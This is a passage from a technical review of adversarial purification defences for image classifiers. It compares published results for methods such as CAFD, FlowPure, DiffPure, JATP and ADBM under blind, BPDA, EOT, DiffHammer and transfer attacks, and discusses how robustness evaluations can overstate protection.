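Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, tested a purifier on a wider range of attacks. Their class activation feature based denoiser (CAFD) trains on an attack that uses neither labels nor the classification loss. The last convolutional layer of a classifier produces K channels of features, and the classifier gives each channel a weight for the class it predicts. Multiplying each channel fᵏ by its weight wᵏ gives the class activation features, Φ(x). The attack looks for an image x̃ that disturbs these features as much as possible:

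maximise ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̃)‖₂, with no pixel value more than 8/255 from its clean value

The attack increases the feature distance between the perturbed image and the clean one, using signed gradient steps and a projection, so it is L-infinity PGD with a different loss. As printed, the algorithm starts from the clean image, where the distance is zero and there is no usable gradient, so the code presumably starts from a slightly perturbed image. The denoiser then learns to reduce the same feature distance between its output and the clean image, with some help from a discriminator. Replacing the feature distance with pixel error gave noticeably weaker protection.

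Zhou and colleagues trained earlier defences on CW examples for comparison. Their text lists nine unseen attacks, but their results table has only eight because it leaves out CW. The table below converts their CIFAR-10 error rates to accuracies.

| Attack | APE-GAN | HGD | Adversarial training | CAFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.82% | 92.36% | 89.66% | 91.10% |
| DDN | 88.25% | 90.82% | 81.93% | 90.76% |
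| TI-DIM | 65.81% | 64.50% | 68.22% | 73.43% |
| PGD | 21.92% | 53.13% | 68.23% | 87.21% |
| Targeted PGD | 37.69% | 68.82% | 69.83% | 89.42% |
| AutoAttack | 23.35% | 54.27% | 69.39% | 88.20% |
| Spatial transform | 75.92% | 80.04% | 78.84% | 81.81% |
| Targeted spatial transform | 78.60% | 81.73% | 79.31% | 82.83% |
| Wasserstein | 23.34% | 53.13% | 60.30% | 64.41% |

DDN searches for a small L2 change. TI-DIM computes its perturbation over many shifted copies of the image so that the perturbation also works on other classifiers. The spatial transform attack moves pixels instead of recolouring them. The Wasserstein attack limits how much brightness it moves and how far.

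CAFD's advantage is largest on PGD and AutoAttack, which are most like its training attack because they use the same norm and the same default budget of 8/255. For the earlier defences, both the norm and the objective were new. On DDN and the spatial attacks, which are less like CAFD's training attack, it is within two points of HGD, and marginally behind on DDN. CAFD trained only on L-infinity perturbations but scored almost as well on DDN as on clean images, which also fits the idea that smallest-change attacks are easy to undo.

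Zhou and colleagues also varied the attack budget and the classifier, both of which a held-out test should cover. As they raised the budget from 6/255 to 16/255, accuracy stayed fairly high up to 12/255, then fell sharply. They also trained the denoiser with a VGG-19 network and placed it in front of other classifiers. Under PGD, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.21% with VGG-19, 81.14% with a ResNet-50 and 79.82% with a Wide-ResNet.

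Which of two defences looks better can depend on whether they are compared by average or worst-case accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, CAFD averages 73.9% over the eight attacks and adversarial training averages 71.6%. But CAFD's lowest accuracy is 41.43%, against TI-DIM, while adversarial training's lowest is 54.74%. On CIFAR-10, CAFD leads on both measures, by about ten points on average accuracy and about four on lowest accuracy.

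### Changes that no norm describes

The spatial attacks in that comparison are a small sample of the attacks that don't have to stay close to the original pixel values. Kang and colleagues built the ImageNet-UA benchmark to cover more of them. Its score is the average UAR over six attacks: an L1 attack, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG form of the image, and artificial fog, snow and Gabor noise (a kind of striped texture). The attacker optimises each of these against the classifier. Optimised snow can fool the classifier with lighter snowflakes than random snow can.

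These results are for classifiers, not purifiers, tested on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The classifiers were adversarially trained on L-infinity attacks with different maximum budgets, given in brightness levels.

| Training budget | Score against L-infinity | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
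| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a budget of 4, the L-infinity score and the average on the other attacks both rose. Beyond 8, the L-infinity score kept rising for a while as the average fell, a decline that testing only on L-infinity would miss. Training on L2 attacks did better, with an average of up to 50.7. Training on both L2 and L-infinity attacks took twice as much computation and reached 50.9.

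A purifier may behave differently, because it is trained to reproduce the clean image rather than predict the label. But the result is still a reason to check other attacks before raising the maximum training budget. FlowPure's limit of 12.75 levels is in the range where Kang and colleagues' classifiers had started to do worse on unforeseen attacks.

The paper first appeared in 2019, and a 2023 version with the same title greatly expands the benchmark. In the 2023 version, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) describe 19 attacks outside the usual norms, 18 of them new. Each attack is a differentiable function A that turns an image x and a list of hidden settings δ into an altered image A(x, δ). The settings might be the brightness of each snowflake or the inputs to a wood-grain pattern. The attacker runs PGD on δ instead of on the pixels, and the budget limits the size of δ. Eight of the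 attacks make up the test, and the score is the average accuracy across them. A human study checked that people could still recognise the images at the test's distortion level.

| Classifier | L-infinity PGD, ε = 4/255 | Average of the eight | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
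| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large and DINOv2 are large networks without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely under ordinary PGD but has a higher average accuracy than either of the adversarially trained ResNets, so accuracy under PGD is a poor guide to the average here. In the last column, only DINOv2 keeps more than 10% accuracy against its most damaging attack.

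These attackers have full access to the classifier, and the setup includes no purifier. For a preprocessor-blind test, an experimenter could run the same eight attacks on the victim classifier and then purify the results. A purifier like FlowPure would probably do badly on some of them, because it has learned to correct each pixel value by at most 0.05, which is too little to uncover what an opaque polygon or a bright snowflake hides.

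All the attacks in ImageNet-UA use gradients, and in the 2023 version they all use PGD. The benchmark therefore tests purifiers on new kinds of changes to images, but not on new ways of searching for those changes. FlowPure's results against Square Attack show that the search method can matter a lot, so ImageNet-UA would be useful alongside AutoAttack but couldn't replace it.

### How these tests can come out too high

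The easiest way to get a good result is to count attacks similar to the training attack as unseen. L-infinity APGD is formally a new attack for FlowPure, and PGD is formally new for CAFD, but a high score on either is little evidence of transfer. Averages are especially sensitive to which attacks are included. FlowPure averages 66.6% over the eight AutoAttack tests. Adding PGD and CW raises the average to 71.6%, while removing the two FAB tests from the original eight lowers it to 57.7%. The lowest score is 10.00% in all three cases.

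Weak budgets can also make a defence look more robust than it is. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a classifier trained on L2 attacks appears to resist warping well at small distortions, but its accuracy collapses at larger ones, while it continues to resist L2 attacks. Testing each attack at only one budget would have missed this. Too large a budget can make a defence look worse than it is, because the attack can destroy what the photograph shows, and no defence could then give the right answer. Testing at several budgets and reporting the undefended victim's accuracy at each makes both mistakes easy to spot.

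Tuning on the held-out attacks is harder to detect from the published numbers. A researcher who tries several noise levels, losses or stopping points and keeps whichever does best on the test attacks has used those attacks in development, even if none of their images appeared in training. The best setting can depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian FlowPure does best with a noise level of 0.1 against preprocessor-blind attacks and 0.25 against an adaptive attacker. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside 11 of their 19 attacks for tuning and forbid defenders to use the other eight, which are kept for testing. A purifier's designers could do the same with a much shorter list, for example by tuning on targeted PGD and FAB and running Square Attack and the L2 attacks only once, after every setting is final.

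## Testing against an attacker who knows about the purifier

A PGD attack can be unseen even by a purifier trained on PGD examples. Collaert and colleagues made FlowPure's training images by running PGD against the victim classifier f. An attacker who knows about the purifier g can instead run PGD against the full pipeline, f(g(x)), with the same norm, loss and budget. PGD follows the gradients of whatever it attacks, so attacking the pipeline produces a different distribution of images, which the purifier has not trained on.

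In the earlier two-pixel example, the classifier outputs the sign of x₁ + 3x₂, and the purifier replaces (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ − x₂, 0), which exactly undoes PGD against the classifier. The full pipeline therefore outputs the sign of x₁ − x₂. Starting from the clean point (0.5, 0) and staying within the original budget, PGD against the pipeline lowers x₁ and raises x₂ to reach (0.2, 0.3), where the score is −0.1 and the label is wrong.

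### Gradients through the purifier

To attack the pipeline, PGD needs to know how the loss changes with each pixel value of the unpurified image. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), where z = g(x)

The factor on the right is the classifier's gradient at the purified image. J_g is the purifier's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output value changes with each input value. Some purifiers include a step that has no derivative, and others run a large network so many times that calculating the gradient takes a great deal of computation. If the attacker's gradient is missing or inaccurate, the attack searches in the wrong direction and the purifier looks more robust than it is. Researchers call this gradient masking.

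In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real purifier forwards but replaces its Jacobian J_g with a simple substitute when computing the gradient. The usual substitute is the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the purifier barely changes the image. BPDA therefore measures resistance to an attacker who can run the purifier but can't differentiate it.

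In the two-value example, BPDA fails. The classifier's score has the gradient (1, 3), so BPDA lowers both values and arrives at (0.2, −0.3), which the purifier restores. A BPDA test would count this point as robust, although an attack that follows the pipeline's true gradient, (1, −1), causes an error.

How much this matters depends on the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that blurring filters and JPEG compression leave a clean image almost unchanged, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that PGD moved CIFAR-10 images an average L2 distance of 1.08 from the clean originals, and that after diffusion purification the average distance was 3.64. The identity function is therefore a poor approximation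 to a diffusion purifier. A better substitute is an easily differentiated network that imitates the purifier, such as the U-net that Räber and colleagues trained for this purpose.

Using exact gradients avoids the approximation but takes a lot of memory, because a diffusion purifier may run its network dozens of times and the calculation needs the intermediate values from every run. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only a few of these values and recomputing the rest, but this takes longer. Some testers instead differentiate a shortened version of the purifier. In Collaert and colleagues' tests, the attacker used a five-step FlowPure to attack a ten-step one.

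### Averaging over random draws

A randomised purifier is also harder to attack because the attacker computes a gradient with one set of random numbers, but the purifier uses a different set on the submitted image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) runs the purifier several times at each attack step and averages the gradients. Testing with EOT measures resistance to a perturbation optimised to work on average across the purifier's random draws.

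Averaging gradients over the purifier's random draws, as EOT does, can weaken an attack. Suppose that raising one pixel value fools the pipeline on 60% of the draws and lowering it fools the pipeline on the other 40%. The gradients from the two groups point in opposite directions and largely cancel, so EOT may hardly change the value.

The DiffHammer attack (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this. At each step it estimates which draws share a weakness, gives their gradients more weight, and updates the perturbation to exploit that weakness. In the example, it would raise the value and succeed on 60% of submissions. To save time, DiffHammer computes a full gradient through only one representative run of the purifier and uses faster, approximate gradients from the others to decide the weighting.

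DiffHammer also measures how often an attack succeeds when the attacker can resubmit the same image. If each try has a 60% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or about 99.99%. Attacks commonly succeed on some tries but not others, as happened for 46.3% of images when Wang, Fu and colleagues attacked DiffPure.

A deterministic purifier gives the same gradient on every run, so there is nothing to average or select. EOT and DiffHammer therefore both reduce to ordinary PGD through the pipeline.

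### The retest of HGD

HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, is deterministic and differentiable, so testing it needs none of these workarounds. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, using the code and trained weights that Liao and colleagues had released. They used ImageNet and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the smallest in the competition.

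Athalye and Carlini's attack reduced accuracy to 0%. When they aimed for specific wrong labels instead of any error, they succeeded every time. Liao and colleagues' loss had dealt with error amplification on attacks that ignored the denoiser, but it gave no protection against an attack that accounted for the denoiser.

The same retest covered Pixel Deflection, which randomly replaces some pixels with their neighbours and then removes the resulting noise. The replacement step has no derivative, so Athalye and Carlini used BPDA, and accuracy again fell to 0%. Because this defence is random, they counted a targeted attack as successful only if the pipeline gave the chosen label in nine of ten tries. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 97% of images.

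### DiffPure's falling accuracy

DiffPure's measured accuracy has fallen more gradually as tests have improved. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared several evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, including the method recommended in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), a review of how earlier work had tested diffusion purifiers. The last row below comes from later tests by Collaert and colleagues with the same budget.

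| Evaluation | Reported by | Average accuracy | Worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Li and colleagues | 81.40% | not given |
| The method from the original DiffPure paper | Li and colleagues | 71.29% | not given |
| Lee and Kim's recommended method | Li and colleagues | 51.13% | not given |
| Exact gradients, 200 steps, 20 draws per step | Li and colleagues | 45.83% | not given |
| DiffHammer | Collaert and colleagues | 40.64% | 17.70% |

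DiffPure's clean accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout. Li and colleagues' attack, in the fourth row, seemed to have reached its limit, since doubling the draws gave an accuracy of 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%. But a different attack can still do better when more of the same attack no longer helps. Wang, Fu and colleagues compared attacks on DiffPure under the same conditions, with a smaller budget of 4/255. Average accuracy was 76.27% under BPDA, 69.80% under PGD with EOT and 66.62% under DiffHammer. DiffHammer also came close to its best result within 26 steps, compared with 125 for PGD.

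The drop from 45.83% to 40.64% in the table is less informative because the two figures come from different experimental setups. DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA was 81.40% in Li and colleagues' tests and 71.74% in Collaert and colleagues', so the setup alone could account for a five-point difference. The drop from 71.74% to 40.64% is more informative because both figures come from Collaert and colleagues' tests. Allowing ten submissions lowers accuracy further, to 17.70%. Some of that loss is due to DiffPure's inconsistency, which also affects clean images.

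To distinguish how much of DiffPure's accuracy under attack comes from removing perturbations and how much from the attacker not knowing the random draw, Yuezhang and Wei used the same random numbers for the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a diffusion purifier's accuracy fell from 71.9% under ordinary PGD to 23.7% with the randomness fixed. When they made the perturbation with one fixed draw and tested it on another, accuracy was 77.4%.

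They explain that each draw effectively gives the attacker a different purifier to fool. Perturbations made for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. EOT raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a given draw to 0.17, which is still low. In effect, an attacker using EOT targets an average of many purifiers and hopes the result works on the one drawn at test time. Yuezhang and Wei also cite a separate study that measured 16.8% with fixed randomness.

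An attacker can't normally know the noise draw in advance, so 23.7% is too pessimistic an estimate for a single submission. It is a better guide to how much protection would remain if an attacker could predict the noise or found a better way to attack without knowing it.

### FlowPure under white-box attack

The deterministic FlowPure models gain nothing from unpredictable noise. Collaert and colleagues tested them at a budget of 8/255 with the following results.

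| Purifier | Blind PGD | BPDA | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: FlowPure, PGD-trained | 92.23% | 13.34% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10: FlowPure, CW-trained | 87.33% | 23.43% | 1.11% |
| CIFAR-10: DiffPure, average | 89.10% | 71.74% | 40.64% |
| CIFAR-10: DiffPure, worst of 10 | 72.25% | 41.40% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-100: FlowPure, PGD-trained | 52.90% | 2.67% | 0.38% |
| CIFAR-100: FlowPure, CW-trained | 28.67% | 2.47% | 0.26% |
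| CIFAR-100: DiffPure, average | 60.03% | 35.52% | 15.87% |
| CIFAR-100: DiffPure, worst of 10 | 35.23% | 14.12% | 5.20% |

The white-box tests used random subsets of 512 images, so an accuracy of 1.17% is about six correct images. DiffHammer ran for 50 steps with up to three restarts. Against a deterministic purifier, it is essentially the PGD attack used in training run for more steps, with the same norm and a budget from the training range. Nearly all of the drop from 92.23% comes from attacking the full pipeline instead of the classifier alone. The extra steps would make little difference to a blind attack, which already fools the classifier almost every time.

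BPDA alone removed most of the PGD-trained model's accuracy, probably because FlowPure changes images so little that the identity function approximates it fairly well. Collaert and colleagues note that the gap in accuracy between BPDA and DiffHammer is smaller for FlowPure than for the other purifiers, and take this as a sign of less gradient masking. But BPDA left the deterministic models with so little accuracy that the gap could not have been large.

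They don't present either model as a defence against informed attackers. They conclude that none of the purifiers they tested is practical against such attackers, and that adversarial training is still more effective. Li and colleagues, for example, report that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 70.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, although it did much worse under L1 and L2 attacks.

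Collaert and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to determinism, since added noise disrupts the precise gradients an attacker needs. Determinism alone may not explain it, because some deterministic purifiers do better. Räber and colleagues attacked purifiers that compress and rebuild an image, including several that use neural networks. They focused on realism, or how closely the rebuilt images resemble natural photographs. A realistic model fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has discarded the original.

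On ImageNet at 8/255, with a ResNet-50 classifier, raising the realism setting from low to high increased one compressor's accuracy under attack from 12.20% to 21.10% and another's from 8.60% to 21.18%. A third compressor, Hyperprior, kept 0.02% accuracy, while its high-realism counterpart kept 6.65%. Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking doesn't explain these results. They tried several adaptive attacks, including BPDA with the U-net substitute and an attack that maximises the compressor's own errors. But they used only ten PGD steps by default, so a longer attack might lower even the best accuracy, which already leaves almost four out of five images misclassified.

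### The dispute over realistic attackers

Collaert and colleagues report the white-box results but argue that these tests should no longer be the main benchmark. Every purifier they studied collapses when the attacker has full gradient access, and they think researchers should put more effort into studying attackers with realistic limits. FlowPure's 92.23% is the relevant figure for the preprocessor-blind attacker, whom they regard as typical.

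Athalye and Carlini reject this kind of claim. Carlini had helped define the oblivious, or preprocessor-blind, attacker to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak one. A defence that withstands this attacker has met only a minimum standard, which they say many published schemes already meet. They expect any serious attacker to consider that a defence may be present and try to get round it. They add that even in the usual black-box setting, the attacker knows what kind of defence is in use but not its exact parameters.

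Collaert and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on adaptive attacks by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry to make the point that fully informed attackers defeat most defences. Räber and colleagues complain that researchers often don't make an honest effort to break their own defences, and want the attacker to study the particular defence and look for a way past it, as a real opponent might.

Some evidence favours Collaert and colleagues. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on SVHN against three query-only attacks, all at 8/255. The undefended classifier's accuracy fell to 9–17%, but DiffPure kept it at about 92%, close to its clean accuracy of 93.93%. This doesn't fit Athalye and Carlini's experience that defences that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box tests too. But DiffPure's outputs are random, which makes it hard for a query-only attacker to tell whether a small change helped. Deterministic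 FlowPure always gives the same output for the same image, so it may be easier to probe. Collaert and colleagues leave query-based tests of the full pipeline to future work.

The disagreement depends largely on how hard it is for an attacker who knows nothing about the purifier to learn enough to attack it. For FlowPure, this might not be very hard, because the code is public and the training images depend only on the classifier, the photographs and the published settings. Based on Collaert and colleagues' timings, an attacker who suspects that FlowPure is in use and has the classifier's weights could train a copy in about 76 hours on one graphics card. The copy would not be identical, so the attacker's success would depend on whether an attack on one purifier also works on another.

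### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this with eight purifiers, including simple filters, JPEG and five diffusion methods, each in front of the same ResNet-50. Their attacker has the classifier's weights but cannot access or even query the purifier in use. Instead, the attacker runs PGD through a public diffusion purifier, chosen as a stand-in, followed by the classifier, with 40 steps and EOT over five draws. They used 500 ImageNet-style images and a budget of 4/255, and compared this attack with ordinary PGD against the classifier alone.

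| Purifier in use | Errors without an attack | Errors under ordinary PGD | Errors under PGD through the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Ordinary PGD causes almost no errors in DiffPure beyond those the purifier causes anyway, and results like this make blind tests look good. When the attack uses the stand-in, more than 60% of images fool the same pipeline.

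Wang, Zheng and colleagues give average success rates of 25.7% for ordinary PGD and 80.4% for the stand-in attack. Both averages include results for the classifier with no purifier, where ordinary PGD succeeds every time. Over the eight purifiers alone, ordinary PGD averages about 16% and the stand-in attack about 79%.

The attack's success depends on the choice of stand-in. When the attacker used a mean filter instead of a diffusion model, the error rate with DiffPure in place was only 7.4%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that weak purifiers leave too many ways to fool the classifier, so an attack on one may rely on changes that a stronger purifier removes. An attacker therefore needs a good stand-in but doesn't need to know the exact purifier.

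These experiments closely match the situation Collaert and colleagues describe, where the classifier is public and the purifier is private. The only difference is that the attacker suspects some kind of purifier is present. Blind accuracy is therefore a weak basis for a security claim, at least for the purifiers in the study.

FlowPure was not among the eight purifiers tested. Its PGD-trained model makes small corrections learned from PGD examples, unlike the diffusion stand-in, so the attack might transfer less well. The attack might still work, though, because images made through a stand-in come from outside FlowPure's source distribution, and FlowPure has done badly on several kinds of image that its training left out. Running the existing attack against FlowPure would show how well it transfers. All eight purifiers were tested with the same classifier, which the attacker knew exactly,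 so the results don't show what would happen if the classifier were private too.

### Checking a published figure

A reader can learn a good deal about a robust accuracy figure from a few details of the test.

- Find out whether the attack targeted the classifier alone or the full pipeline. For PGD-trained FlowPure on CIFAR-10, this is the difference between 92.23% and 1.17%.
- If the attack was BPDA with the identity as its substitute, check how much the purifier changes a clean image. The larger the change, the less a high score means.
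- For a randomised purifier, look for the number of draws averaged at each step and for a worst-of-N figure, and compare the latter with worst-of-N accuracy on clean images.
- See whether the testers tried more steps and more draws. If accuracy was still falling when they stopped, the published figure is too high. If it had levelled off, a different attack might still lower it.
- Check the number of test images. With 512 images and an accuracy near 45%, chance alone gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.
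- Ask whether anyone designed an attack for this particular defence. Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim tested their own improved purifier only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure.
- If the claim concerns only blind attackers, look for a test in which the attacker guesses that a purifier is present and uses a public one as a stand-in.

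## Training on attacks aimed at the whole pipeline

A purifier trained only on attacks against the classifier is not trained on the images that an attacker who knows about the purifier would submit. One remedy is to generate training images by attacking the full pipeline f(g(x)), and to generate new ones as the purifier g changes. Each round uses an attack such as PGD to search for an image x* within the budget that maximizes the pipeline's loss. It then updates the purifier's weights to correct for the attack, keeping the classifier f fixed. The source distribution therefore changes during training, as it does in adversarial training.

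In the earlier two-value example, the purifier (x₁ − x₂, 0) undid every PGD attack on the classifier but failed on (0.2, 0.3), which came from an attack on the pipeline. Retraining on that point alone could produce the purifier (x₁ + x₂, 0), which maps it back to the clean point (0.5, 0) exactly. But PGD against the new pipeline lowers both values to (0.2, −0.3), where the new score is −0.1. The first purifier could handle that attack, so retraining could alternate between the two purifiers forever. Training on both attacks can instead produce (x₁, 0), which restores neither point exactly but gives both a score of 0.2 and so the right label. In practice, the purifier changes only slightly between batches of attacks, which makes such a compromise easier to reach.

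The attack also takes much more computation, because every PGD step has to pass through the purifier as well. Ten PGD steps through a ten-step FlowPure would take 100 passes through its network. At Collaert and colleagues' speed of about 0.31 seconds per training pass, their 300,000 batches would take more than 100 days on one graphics card, compared with about 50 hours for attacks on the classifier alone. The methods below all use a faster purifier, a faster attack or both.

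### Purifiers that weaken a robust classifier

Zhou and colleagues put purifiers in front of CIFAR-10 classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training, in the same study where they measured how far a purifier can move an attacked image. Three of the purifiers were existing designs: APE-GAN's generator, HGD and the self-supervised purifier NRP. The fourth was their own, JATP (joint adversarial training based pre-processing). The table gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on the whole pipeline, with a budget of 8/255. MMA and MART are variants of adversarial training.

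| Purifier | Standard adversarial training | MMA | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.29% | 43.56% | 48.54% |
| APE-GAN | 27.35% | 29.02% | 34.34% |
| HGD | 7.86% | 9.09% | 10.97% |
| NRP | 13.71% | 16.56% | 21.32% |
| JATP | 41.65% | 41.73% | 46.75% |

All three older purifiers made the classifiers easier to attack, and HGD lowered their accuracy under attack by at least 34 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues call this the robustness degradation effect. Adversarial training had exposed the classifiers to changes of up to 8 brightness levels, but a purifier can turn a small change into a larger one. The distances from the clean originals given earlier were 7.51 for attacked images and 18.68 for purified ones. These appear to be average changes in brightness levels, since the budget was 8. If so, the average change in the purified images was more than twice the largest change the classifier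 had trained on.

Zhou and colleagues first retrained APE-GAN and HGD on PGD examples made against the full pipeline, keeping each method's original loss. Both purifiers became more robust, but not enough to remove the degradation, so JATP also changes the loss.

### How JATP trains

JATP's training attack doesn't use labels. It searches within the perturbation budget for the image that, after purification, produces features in the classifier furthest from those of the clean image. Zhou and colleagues measure the features at the end of the third block of a ResNet-18, because earlier layers respond to simple patterns and later ones are too closely tied to the labels. They cite earlier work suggesting that such attacks transfer better between models.

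The purifier then trains on three losses together:

L = L_class + 5 · w · L_feat + 3 · L_pix

L_pix is the L2 distance between the purified image g(x*) and the clean image x. L_feat is the mean squared difference between the classifier's features for the purified attacked image and for the purified clean image. Its weight w is 1 minus the probability the pipeline gives to the correct class on the clean image, so images that are hard to classify even without an attack count more.

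The classification loss is

L_class = −log p_y − log(1 − p_k)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class after purification and p_k is that of the likeliest wrong class. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second penalises a single strong rival. If the correct class has a probability of 0.6 and one wrong class has 0.3, the loss is 0.87. If the correct class still has 0.6 but no wrong class has more than 0.1, it is 0.62.

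When Zhou and colleagues removed the pixel loss, the purifier worked less well with classifiers it had not been trained with. Removing either of the other losses made it much less robust.

### What JATP gains

JATP trained its purifier with a classifier that had been trained using TRADES, another kind of adversarial training. With the purifier in front of that classifier, accuracy was 46.14% under PGD and 43.25% under AutoAttack, compared with 34.94% and 16.35% for APE-GAN. These tests are fairly strong because JATP's purifier adds no random noise that the attacks would need to average over, and AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

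However, the comparison with no purifier is more important. Zhou and colleagues moved JATP without retraining to the three classifiers in the table and tested it with PGD, PGD with a different loss, and a Wasserstein attack. In all nine combinations, accuracy was 0.5 to 2.7 points lower with JATP than with the classifier alone. JATP did raise accuracy on clean images by 0.3 to 1.3 points, but its training mostly made the purifier less harmful.

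A second version, in which the purifier and classifier were trained together, came closer. When Zhou and colleagues transferred its purifier to the same three classifiers, adding the purifier improved on the classifier alone in four of the nine combinations, by less than a point each time. Every classifier in these experiments was already robust, so the results don't show whether training a purifier on pipeline attacks would enable it to protect an ordinary classifier.

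### ADBM's path from attacked to clean

Li and colleagues trained a purifier on attacks aimed at the whole pipeline, using ordinary classifiers. Their adversarial diffusion bridge model, ADBM, starts from DiffPure's diffusion model, which was trained only on clean photographs and so preserves any part of the attack that survives the added noise as if it were part of the picture. Adding more noise would hide more of the attack, but also more of the photograph. ADBM fine-tunes the diffusion model so that removing the noise also removes the attack.

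At time t, a diffusion model multiplies the image by √a_t and adds Gaussian noise n multiplied by √(1 − a_t). The number a_t is 1 at t = 0 and falls as t increases. Purification starts at a chosen time T, when the noisy image still contains the perturbation δ, and should end at t = 0 with the clean photograph x. ADBM joins these two points with a shifted path:

x_t = √a_t · (x + δ) + √(1 − a_t) · n − k_t · δ

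k_t = √a_t − a_T (1 − a_t) / ( √a_t (1 − a_T) )

The coefficient k_t controls how much of the perturbation the path has removed. It rises from 0 at time T, when the whole perturbation is present, to 1 at t = 0, when none is left. Many other curves have the same end points. Li and colleagues derived this one by requiring δ to cancel out of the formula for each reverse step, because a purifier in use receives only the sum x + δ and can't separate the two.

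The formula is easier to interpret as the share of the attack that remains, relative to the photograph:

r_t = [ (1 − a_t) / a_t ] / [ (1 − a_T) / a_T ]

The fraction of the attack that remains at time t is the noise-to-signal ratio at that time divided by the ratio at the start of purification, so the attack shrinks in proportion to the noise. For example, if a_T is 0.9, 47% of the attack remains when a_t reaches 0.95, and 9% remains at 0.99.

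An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the noise n. ADBM's network n_θ learns to predict the noise plus a multiple of the perturbation:

L = E ‖ n + s_t · δ − n_θ(x_t, t) ‖²

s_t = a_T √(1 − a_t) / ( (1 − a_T) √a_t )

When a_T is 0.9, the multiple s_t is 3 at the start of purification and shrinks to 0 at the end. When δ is zero, the formula becomes the ordinary diffusion loss, so ADBM can start from an existing model. Fine-tuning took 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

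Li and colleagues prove that if this loss reached zero, ADBM would restore every clean image perfectly in a single reverse step. In practice it can't reach zero, because a purifier trained on squared error can only learn an average correction for each input. The guarantee also covers only the perturbations used to compute the loss. They also state a theorem that ADBM is more likely than DiffPure to recover a clean image if both take infinitely many steps. In the proof, however, they drop a normalising factor from each probability before comparing them, and the two factors may not be equal, so the experiments are better evidence.

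### Three PGD steps through a moving purifier

ADBM's training perturbations δ come from running PGD through the purifier and classifier, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Two shortcuts reduce the computation. The attack uses the network's one-step estimate of the clean image instead of running the whole reverse process, passes that estimate to the classifier, and changes δ to raise the classification loss. Li and colleagues also draw the time t and the noise n once per training step and keep them fixed while PGD computes δ and the network trains on it. If t and n changed with every PGD step, the attack would need EOT.

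PGD takes only three steps of 8/255. Each step is as long as the whole budget, so an attack that starts from the clean image can change each pixel value only by −8, 0 or +8 levels, apart from clipping. This is much coarser than FlowPure's attack, which takes ten steps of 2/255, but the purifier trains on new perturbations throughout.

Li and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 without each of its three design choices, averaging accuracy over L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks.

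| Training perturbations | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attack raises the diffusion loss instead of the classifier's | 50.1% |
| Time t not fixed | 50.2% |
| Noise n not fixed | 50.2% |
| All three choices in place | 53.5% |
| DiffPure, no adversarial fine-tuning | 49.1% |

Removing any one of these choices left ADBM only about a point better than DiffPure. This supports the argument that the training attack has to be computed properly. But the differences are small given that the full ADBM and DiffPure results each had a standard deviation of about two points across three runs of 512 images.

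### Where ADBM's robustness to new norms comes from

In their main tests, Li and colleagues attacked ADBM with 200 steps of PGD, using exact gradients averaged over 20 random draws per step. The budgets were 8/255 for L-infinity, 12 for L1 and 1 for L2. ADBM and the adversarially trained classifier in the table had both been trained only on L-infinity attacks. Li and colleagues tested the classifier with AutoAttack.

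| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

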